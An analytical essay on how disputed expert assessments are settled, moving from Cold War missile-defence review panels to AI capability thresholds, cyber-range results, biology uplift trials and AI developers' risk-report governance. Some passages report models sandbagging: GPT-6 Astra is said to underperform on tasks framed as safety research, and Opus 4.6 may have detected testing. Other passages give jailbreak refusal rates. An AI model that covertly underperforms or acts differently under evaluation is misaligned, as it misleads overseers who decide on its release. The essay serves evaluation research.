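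This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can write a factual question, but a weaker one to the problem of the two judges, because Mazur ended the power-line trial before anyone ruled on the claims. A court could avoid much of the difficulty by stating how strong the evidence is, such as "one time in ten", and leaving elected officials to decide how strong it must be. Somebody still has to choose which questions the court hears, and that choice caused much of the trouble in an inquiry that began in 1969.

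### An inquiry into scientists' conduct

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptors meant mainly to protect the silos of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter supported it. He and the Pentagon estimated that without it, only 5 percent of the missiles, or 50, would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed Safeguard, estimated that at least 25 percent would survive.

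That November, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, whose members use mathematics to analyse decisions, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The council agreed within three days and invited Rathjens and two colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, to take part. They could also have nominated a member of the panel, according to a newspaper column by Joseph Alsop that a senator placed in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). The three refused because Wohlstetter, their chief opponent, belonged to the society and they did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) defends their refusal, though the federation's leaders had opposed Safeguard.

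The society published the report in September 1971, two years after the Senate voted on Safeguard. The six panel members found that the opponents' analyses were often misleading or wrong, and that the opponents had mixed the roles of analyst and advocate. In one critique, for example, the three scientists counted the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites as the cost of protecting Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. The panel approved of Wohlstetter's work.

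Eight of the society's 13 officers and council members had voted to release the report, including two who had helped to write it. The other five issued a minority statement arguing that the society should not act as a court, and that this inquiry had lacked ground rules, full access to the evidence and any power to summon witnesses. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote from the White House to congratulate the society on "a magnificent service". Philip Morse, the society's first president, announced that he would leave if most members approved of settling disputes this way.

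### Garwin's criticism and the society's defence

The society's journal printed 19 letters under the title *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). The longest attack came from Richard Garwin, who had opposed the system that preceded Safeguard. He thought the panel had acted as a court without a court's protections. He also made two criticisms that apply to any panel.

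His first was that the panel took the Pentagon's assumptions for granted. An important one was that the Soviet Union could "reprogram" its missiles, meaning that when one failed it could quickly aim another at the same silo. The Pentagon expected 420 large Soviet missiles with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. Suppose a fifth of the warheads fail and the rest destroy their targets. Without reprogramming, 740 silos face one warhead and 260 face two, so the number that survive is

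740 × 0.2 + 260 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 158

With perfect reprogramming, the 1,008 warheads that work are enough to destroy every silo. The difference of 158 missiles accounts for most of the gap between Rathjens's estimate and Wohlstetter's. Garwin accepted that reprogramming was possible in principle, but he doubted that Soviet planners would rely on it for a surprise attack.

Two of the panel's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, replied that this input had not been decisive. Wohlstetter had reached nearly the same result by assuming more, smaller warheads on each missile and no reprogramming, and they said his opponents had never answered that calculation. If they were right, the panel did not need to rule on reprogramming. Stanley La Vallee, who supported the inquiry, thought the panel should not have ruled on it, because what Soviet engineers would choose to build was a matter of judgement.

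Garwin also criticized how the panel assigned the burden of proof. The panel had written that supporters of a missile defence should show that it would be desirable in some reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents had to show that it would be undesirable in all of them. Under that rule, Weber could win by describing one plausible year of calm weather, and Ortiz would have to prove that the drones would fail in every plausible year. Garwin compared the decision to buying car insurance, which would pay off in some futures but may still cost too much. La Vallee also thought the rule put too much of the burden on the opponents.

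Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, defended the society, saying that it had examined only professional standards in operations research, which its charter made it responsible for. It had sent Wohlstetter's full complaint to the three scientists, and four months before publication it had sent a draft to everyone significantly affected by the findings and offered to print their replies. The three had turned down both offers. Miser added that the minority had not disputed any of the panel's findings, and that nobody had yet shown one to be wrong. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, argued that a wider inquiry would have been far beyond the panel's means.

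Miser's account of the procedure is strong, and the scientists would have been in a better position if they had replied to the draft. The defence of the inquiry's scope is less convincing, because a panel can find real faults in one side's arithmetic and still mislead people about which side was right. According to the federation, the panel examined only the issues that Wohlstetter had suggested. Congress needed to know whether Safeguard would protect the missiles, and Rathjens had a good case on that question. He had testified that Safeguard would add very little protection whenever the Minutemen became vulnerable, and by 1970 the Pentagon was planning the smaller, cheaper radars that he and his allies had recommended.

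The choice of members also caused trouble. One member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate, and the federation reported that Rathjens had once removed him from a senior post. According to Alsop, Berger denied having a grudge, and the panel included both former supporters and former opponents of missile defence. But the society's ethics committee apparently did not know about Berger's history with Rathjens, which it could have discovered by asking each member to declare past dealings with the people under investigation.

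### A panel that never met

In April 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published Ashton Carter's paper on laser satellites. Two weapons laboratories and several contractors reviewed it for the Pentagon, and on 4 June the deputy defence secretary asked OTA to withdraw it because of "serious errors". On 20 June he asked for an independent panel that both sides could accept. OTA declined a week later. It had already referred the matter to experts it had chosen, and it would not tell the Pentagon who they were.

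Simon Worden of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) office and Richard Garwin gave opposite accounts of this on the letters page of Physics Today in July 1986. Worden complained that OTA had sent back a one-page summary that answered none of the technical points. He also said that the reviewers had already objected to SDI on political or strategic grounds. Three other scientists, including Robert Jastrow, had told a senator that the paper contained errors. At the end of July 1984, OTA's own director had written that the issues were still "very much open".

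Garwin said the reviewers were Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research; and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. He thought any doubts they had about SDI would not have affected a technical review. He also cited Major General John Toomay, who had helped lead the study on which the SDI programme was based. Toomay had written to OTA that the Pentagon's published comments contained "falsehoods, irrelevancies and misinterpretations". Worden replied that Toomay had seen only a press release and had raised no further concerns after receiving the technical details. Toomay told Garwin by telephone in 1986 that he had seen no reason to change his statement.

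Both sides had a reasonable case. OTA worked for Congress, and if it had given the Pentagon a veto over the reviewers, every department that disliked one of its papers could have demanded the same. But the Pentagon could not challenge reviewers whose names it did not know, or answer reasoning it had not seen. OTA could have kept control of the panel by publishing a list of, say, nine candidates, letting the Pentagon reject three, and choosing from the other six.

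A critic's computer model did more to narrow the dispute than either set of reviewers. Christopher Cunningham wrote a critique of Carter's analysis in 1984, and OTA used his model in its 1985 assessment.

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society ran a review that the Pentagon helped with and outsiders could mostly accept. In November 1983 its council authorised a study of lasers and particle beams as weapons against missiles. A month later the Pentagon's head of research encouraged the study, writing that an impartial one could help bring scientific opinion together. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) covers the rest of the study's history, up to publication.

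Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for laser research, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the group of sixteen. Eight members came from universities and four from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and the US Military Academy. A separate committee reviewed their work. It included Townes, two men who had opposed Safeguard in 1969, and a physicist from Livermore. Physics Today (1987) reported that two foundations gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest. President Reagan's science adviser had offered to seek federal money, but the study did not use any.

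The SDI office gave the group secret information on the understanding that the report would be unclassified. The group first met in February 1985 and submitted its text in September 1986. In December the SDI office told the group that about half of it was classified. The members went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, replacing secret figures with published figures or their own calculations. In March 1987 the office sent back a version with cuts that the group would not accept, and Patel negotiated to restore some of the material. The society released the report on 23 April, 26 months after the first meeting. George Pake, who led the review committee, wrote that the only significant loss was some detail about how an attacker could respond. He also assured readers that no secret information would overturn the basic conclusions.

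*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) found that every candidate weapon needed to improve by a factor of 100 or more in power and beam quality. The excimer laser, a type of ground-based laser, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules and needed at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. It also found that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

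The group did not estimate costs or study software, and it barely considered interceptors. It also declined to say whether a missile defence would work. Patel told reporters that nobody knew "what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

### Was the shortfall a factor of 10 or 100?

Within a month, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos and Lowell Wood of Livermore accused the study group of errors that all made missile defence look harder. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987) repeated the accusation and called on the society to withdraw the report.

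Their best example was the chemical laser, which gets its energy from burning gases. The group had estimated that a useful weapon needed about 20 megawatts. The report's summary gave the power already achieved as more than 200 kilowatts, which left a shortfall of about a factor of 100. But according to the body of the report, a laser had exceeded 1 megawatt, which reduces the shortfall to no more than a factor of 20. Canavan and Wood put the shortfall at roughly a factor of 10.

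Physics Today (1987) explained why the two figures differed. The group had used the higher one, but the SDI office changed it during the security review. After a trade magazine printed the correct number, the office allowed the group to restore it. The group corrected the chapter on lasers but forgot the summary. Canavan's side pointed out that the SDI office had commented only on what was classified, and that the society was responsible for its own editing.

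The two sides then debated ten technical points in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). Bloembergen and Patel admitted the mistake about chemical lasers and corrected the shortfall to a factor of 20, a fifth of the earlier figure. They added that engineers could not scale up the design that had reached 1 megawatt, so a weapon would still need a different design that nobody had demonstrated.

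A larger disagreement, over excimer lasers, came from different assumptions. The group had said the lasers needed 1 gigawatt of power, and the critics said 6 megawatts, about 160 times less. Canavan assumed that the beam's spot on the missile would have a radius of 10 centimetres. At 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, destroying the missile takes about 1.6 megajoules. Three-quarters of the energy is lost on the way, so the laser has to produce about 6 megajoules. Bloembergen and Patel thought that a beam sent up through the atmosphere and around several mirrors would cover at least 10 to 20 times that area. That would take about 25 megajoules at the missile, or 100 at the laser.

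This accounts for a factor of about 16. The remaining factor of 10 arose because the group's gigawatt was for one laser destroying ten missiles a second, while the critics' 6 megawatts was for each of ten lasers destroying one. All ten together would need 60 megawatts. Anyone who wanted to settle the rest of the argument could now investigate how tightly a beam could be focused after passing through the air and the mirrors.

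Canavan still thought the group should redo or remove much of its analysis, and more than 50 members of Congress had asked him to answer its defence. The society did not withdraw the report, and a physics journal published it in July 1987 with the laser figure corrected and a few passages reworded. The SDI office accepted that the group had described the existing technology accurately, but called many of the conclusions "unduly pessimistic". Robert Park, who ran the society's Washington office, wrote in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* (1987) that Canavan and Wood had made the only technical challenge. The group's forecast that no substantial beam weapon would be in service before 2000 proved correct, though the end of the Cold War would have slowed the programme anyway.

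### Why one verdict held

| | Operations research inquiry, 1971 | OTA's review, 1984 | Physicists' study, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A complaint from one side of the debate | The Pentagon's demand that OTA withdraw a paper | The society's own decision, with the Pentagon's encouragement |
| Members | Six, including a former official from the debate | Three, whose names OTA at first withheld | 16, from universities, industry and government laboratories |
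| Subject | How scientists had behaved | Whether to withdraw the paper | What the technology could do |
| Treatment of inputs | Accepted most of the Pentagon's | Gave the Pentagon a one-page summary | Chose and published its own |
| Outcome | Council split 8 to 5 | Neither side changed its view | Unanimous report, later corrected |

Three cases are too few to prove which features mattered, but they do show that neither a right of reply nor eminent reviewers guarantees that the losing side will accept the findings. The operations research society offered the people it criticized a right of reply and still failed to persuade them. The Pentagon dismissed OTA's reviewers even though they were highly eminent.

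The Pentagon supported the physicists' study before anyone knew the result, which seems to have helped. Officials who had welcomed an impartial review and briefed its members could hardly claim afterwards that the society should not have conducted it. In 1971 and 1984, by contrast, the two sides were already fighting when someone proposed a judge, and each could guess which side a particular panel would favour.

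The mixture of members made their agreement more informative. Sixteen opponents of missile defence could easily have agreed with each other, so a unanimous report from them would have been of little use. Bloembergen and Patel said that their group held widely differing political views and reached agreement by removing political statements and narrowing each disputed input to a reasonable range. Because they published those inputs, Canavan could show exactly where he disagreed, and they could correct a number without giving up the conclusion. The operations research panel had judged people's professional standards, which made it much harder for either side to concede a point.

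Because the panel had access to secret data, the SDI office could make changes to the study, and those changes led to its most embarrassing mistake. A panel in this position should agree beforehand that officials may delete a figure but not replace it, and should check its summary against the full text after every round of cuts.

The society also made itself easier to criticize. Soon after the report came out, the society's council issued a statement opposing early deployment of missile defences. The systems closest to deployment used interceptors, which the group had not studied. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society, rightly called the council's actions political as well as scientific. The council could have issued no statement, or waited until it had a study of interceptors to cite.

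## Estimating whether an AI model has crossed a threshold

Physicists studying beam weapons could compare the power of an existing laser with the power a weapon would need. People who judge AI models have test scores, but the thresholds mostly describe what an attacker could do with a model's help, or how much harm would follow. Using a score to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold takes at least six inputs, and honest people can choose each one differently.

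| Input | Choice that lowers the estimate | Choice that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Long practical tasks | Short written questions |
| Effort to get the best out of the model | A few attempts with a small computing budget | Many attempts with a large budget and good tools |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Comparison group | People who use other AI tools | People who have only a search engine |
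| Attacker | An amateur who gives up after a refusal | A practised criminal who keeps trying |
| Step from test to harm | Defenders stop most attacks | Attackers succeed as often as the model did in the test |

### What a test score depends on

Whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold can depend on the tasks and the comparison group. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. But in a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to o3 and other models finished the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. A critic could cite the written test to argue that o3 has crossed a threshold, and a developer could cite the trial to argue that it hasn't.

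*Capability elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts and tools, so a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. On the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 percent when testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on one budget might therefore succeed for an attacker with a larger one.

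Two results reported under one model name may also come from different versions of the model. Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in three of ten runs and later in six of ten. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* attributes the second result to a newer version. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate, since six successes are consistent with any true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

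Safeguards can matter more than anything else in the table. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent of requests in a test of advanced cybersecurity work, while a version for vetted defenders responded to 95 percent. But on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, OpenAI found that Sol refused only 59 percent of the time. The two tests used different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer could say that Sol answers 1.5 percent of dangerous requests and a critic could say 41 percent. The better figure depends on whether the assumed attacker knows any jailbreaks. (OpenAI's newer Astra refused 91.5 percent on the jailbreak set.)

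An attacker may also be able to use another model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A critic can argue that safeguards therefore delay attackers by only a few months, while a developer can argue that its own release adds little to what criminals will soon have anyway. AISI warned that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps closed ones made in spring 2026.

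### Tests that are too easy and models that hold back

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A model that can only just solve the older problems could score 100 percent on the original test, and so could one that can solve much harder problems.

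Saturation is a particular problem when tests are used to rule out a capability. Once models pass, the developer can correctly say that the test was too easy to prove anything, and the critic can correctly say that the model has passed every test it took. They need a harder test to settle the dispute. Anterola and colleagues excluded several well-known cyber and biology tests because models had saturated them.

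A model that covertly underperforms can make the estimate too low. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 30 percent of attempts at full effort but deliberately fails four attempts in ten. Testers will see a success rate of about 18 percent, and the chance of no successes in ten runs rises from 3 percent to 14 percent. They might then wrongly conclude that the model can't carry out the attack.

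In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when a task was framed as safety research and 16 percent when a matched task was framed as capabilities research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (IT之家). An over-cautious model would bias a test of dangerous abilities just as much as a scheming one. Testers can check for this bias as OpenAI did, by giving a model the same task under two descriptions.

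### The UK's hardest simulated network

After Mythos completed the 32-step attack in April, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). The network it attacked had weak defences and a route that the designers had planted. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

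Two models had solved Zero Energy by 1 December, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulation imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI told the models to take over an administrator's account in the research part of the network and gave them no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

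Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this network above about 70 percent. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because runs on one network can't show how much the success rate varies between networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
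- The network had automated protection, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they never had to break in from outside.

The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. This probably made the attack easier in some ways but harder in others, since real companies have old equipment and careless staff that an attacker can exploit. AISI regards the result as a minimum because a larger budget, better tools or a human expert might have improved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so many attackers could afford to try more than once.

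A model can meet OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold in two ways. The first is exploiting unknown flaws in many real-world systems, and the result provides little evidence about this because AISI tested one simulated company. The second is carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The result provides more evidence about this, since Zero Energy gave the models a hardened target and only a goal, but the configuration mistake removed the first stage of the attack. AISI said its findings support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical but need careful interpretation (CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*).

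*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, seems to conflict with AISI's December result. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be correct because "hardened" has no agreed definition. Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Nobody was watching AISI's network, so the December result does not cover avoiding detection, the one skill in Irregular's tests that had hardly improved. AISI plans a version with separate starting points inside and outside the network. A company would probably learn more about its own risk from adding a team of human defenders.

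### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use a formula to get from test results to harm. For each kind of cyberattack, the expected harm in a year is

attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. This difference is then multiplied by an *exposure* figure that depends on how the developer releases the model. The figure is 1 for ordinary public access, 2 for a model that anyone can download, and far below 1 for a programme that admits only vetted customers.

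In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Without AI, the formula has 50,000 attempts a year on large companies, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model like Mythos adds 5,000 attempts. Their success rate is set at 60 percent because Mythos completed the simulated attack in six of ten runs, so they add $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the formula gives $67.9 billion a year in extra harm from a public release.

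| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from cybercrime today | $500 billion a year | An outside estimate, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Success rate of AI-assisted ransomware and data theft at large companies | 60 percent | Six of ten runs on a simulated network |
| Success rates of other AI-assisted attacks | 0.1 to 30 percent | The authors' own judgement |
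| Division of the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | The authors' own judgement, adjusted to add up to the total |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2 to 20 percent | The authors' own judgement |
| Exposure under each kind of release | 0 to 2 | The authors' own judgement |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures illustrative. But the one input that comes from testing an AI model has surprisingly little effect on the total. If Mythos had failed all ten runs, the total would still be $49.9 billion, most of it from phishing and other simple frauds, so for a public release the test result can't change whether the estimate exceeds $1 billion.

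The measured figure is also an uncertain estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4 percent instead of 60 when they multiply separate chances of success for each phase of a company break-in, and they leave the conflict unresolved. Using 8.4 percent would cut the estimated harm from the two kinds of attack whose estimates depend on this figure from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

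A critic could object that $67.9 billion is too low. It counts only new attempts, although the formula also allows for existing criminals becoming more successful. If the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60 percent of the time, the extra harm from ransomware would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change for all but the most sophisticated kinds of attack raises the total to about $164 billion. A developer could reply that the formula leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from the simpler attacks, the $67.9 billion total would fall to $30.7 billion.

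The sum treats the ten kinds of attack as separate, although criminals often use passwords stolen in one attack to begin another. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. These can represent such links and update their estimates as evidence arrives, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

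### Two sides of a billion-dollar line

California's law counts damage of more than $1 billion as one form of catastrophe, and Anterola and colleagues use that figure for comparison. Damage from a public release would exceed it for any cybercrime total in their range. A programme for vetted customers is a closer case. A developer might use their central figures, while a critic might take the top of the range for cybercrime and assume that twice as many criminals get past the vetting.

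| | Developer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from cybercrime today | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| Extra harm from a public release | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Share of that harm left after vetting | 0.47 percent | 0.93 percent |
| Extra harm from the vetted programme | $0.32 billion | $1.26 billion |

Both sets of inputs are defensible, since nobody has published a good measurement of how many criminals get through. Neither of the critic's changes alone would raise the estimate above the threshold, because each only doubles the developer's $0.32 billion.

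The break-even share is about 1.5 percent with the developer's figure for cybercrime and 0.74 percent with the critic's. An auditor who measured a share below 0.74 percent or above 1.5 percent could therefore settle the matter even if the developer and the critic still disagreed about the cost of cybercrime. For part of the audit, the auditor could simply submit applications from fake companies and count how many the developer accepted. Stolen accounts and jailbreaks would need separate tests.

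The two sides would also have to agree on what the threshold means. The law's billion dollars refers to a single incident, while the formula adds up a year of mostly small crimes. With the formula's inputs for a public release, the two kinds of attack that average more than a billion dollars would succeed because of AI only about once in 380 years. Attacks through a widely used software supplier, which average $500 million, would succeed because of AI about once in three years, and some of those would exceed a billion.

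Zero Energy bears on one of these inputs. In July, with Mythos in mind, Anterola and colleagues gave AI-assisted attacks on hardened organisations a 1 percent chance of success, which adds about $60 million a year. At 20 percent, the rate they assume for today's most skilled attackers, these attacks alone would add $1.25 billion. Given its conditions, the December result doesn't establish a 20 percent rate, but it makes 1 percent harder to defend for the newer models.

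### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and stopped before reaching a figure. Cybercrime is common enough that breach reports and insurance claims can eventually show that an estimate is wrong. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three inputs, but nobody can check the estimates against events. Earthquake panels have the same difficulty with the rarest earthquakes.

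Models already score near the maximum on many written tests of biological knowledge, but few or no tests cover the practical stages. Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole process. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no uncertainty ranges, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested.

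Better information helps less if the practical work is still the obstacle. Suppose a project needs a good plan, which an amateur has a 20 percent chance of producing, and skilled laboratory work, which succeeds 5 percent of the time. The chance of both is 1 percent. If AI raises the chance of a good plan to 90 percent, the chance of both is 4.5 percent. A developer can say that the project will still fail more than 95 percent of the time, and a critic can say that AI has made success more than four times as likely.

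Anterola and colleagues would base a future threshold on the ratio but mainly count the help a model gives with the practical stages. They also warn that those stages may be easier than they look. If there are two independent ways to do the laboratory work, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10 percent. Laboratory automation could raise that chance further.

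### A laboratory trial that both sides can cite

A direct way to measure how much an AI model helps in practice is to put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Forecasters had tried to predict the results of this trial.

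The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The preregistered main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

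Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

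A developer can say that the best models of the time, without their safety filters, made no significant difference in the largest trial of its kind, and that an effect much above 2.6 looks unlikely. It can add that the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. A critic can reply that the range includes a doubling, and that the participants used AI poorly. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An attacker with more practice, or more than eight weeks, might have done better.

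The trial neither shows nor rules out that the models gave substantial help, so the outcome of their argument depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

A larger trial could narrow the range, but it would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Choosing a main measure on which more people can score, such as the number of steps completed, would be cheaper, provided both sides agree beforehand how much extra progress would count as significant help.

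It would also need current models. Participants had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 from the start, but GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A developer who cites it for a model released in late 2026 has to explain why more than a year of progress would have made no difference to a novice.

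## Disputed threshold decisions by AI developers and their outside review

When both sides of a dispute over an AI capability threshold can cite the same trial, the decision goes to whoever has the authority to make it, which is nearly always the company that built the model. Outsiders challenged several of these decisions in 2026, and in one case a reviewer with access to the company's private evidence published a point-by-point criticism.

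### Who makes the decision

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its current models. Its own experts choose the evidence and write a draft, which colleagues criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They also propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to choose some of the company's directors without owning shares in it.

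The board and the Trust usually hear about a decision on a Risk Report after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work similarly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, the chief executive or someone they name makes it, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to governance bodies inside Google.

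When Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve AI developers, they often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. The scores measure what companies have written down, so some may do more than they promise. But governance was where the typical company lagged furthest behind its competitors' best practice, which suggests that companies could improve their governance without waiting for better science.

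Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund call that threshold a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, and if the company wrongly concludes that one has not, the policy doesn't require anyone outside to check.

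Since April, the Trust has been able to demand a review anyway. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Internally, at least 200 employees receive the complete report, and staff can complain anonymously if they think the company has broken its policy. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, but this is not an independent opinion because Claude is the company's own AI model.

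### A survey of 16 employees

The best-documented dispute began on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It had used tests to rule out that capability, but they were no longer much help.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, says the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one research set. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have counted as ruling out the threshold. The designer of the tasks had chosen the 0.6 cutoff by judgement. Anthropic's charts of its models' progress showed no clear acceleration, but the company had low confidence in the charts.

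The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better software tools around it. According to the report, none believed it could. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it had raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive.

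In the first round of answers, five of the 16 respondents chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

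The reliance on a survey drew criticism. The day after the release, *Going in blind*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, treated the survey as a sign that models were improving faster than the tests. It quoted Chris Painter of METR, who warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

### What METR objected to

METR began its official review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. METR examined the inputs as well as the reasoning, unlike the 1971 operations research panel, which had accepted most of the Pentagon's assumptions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

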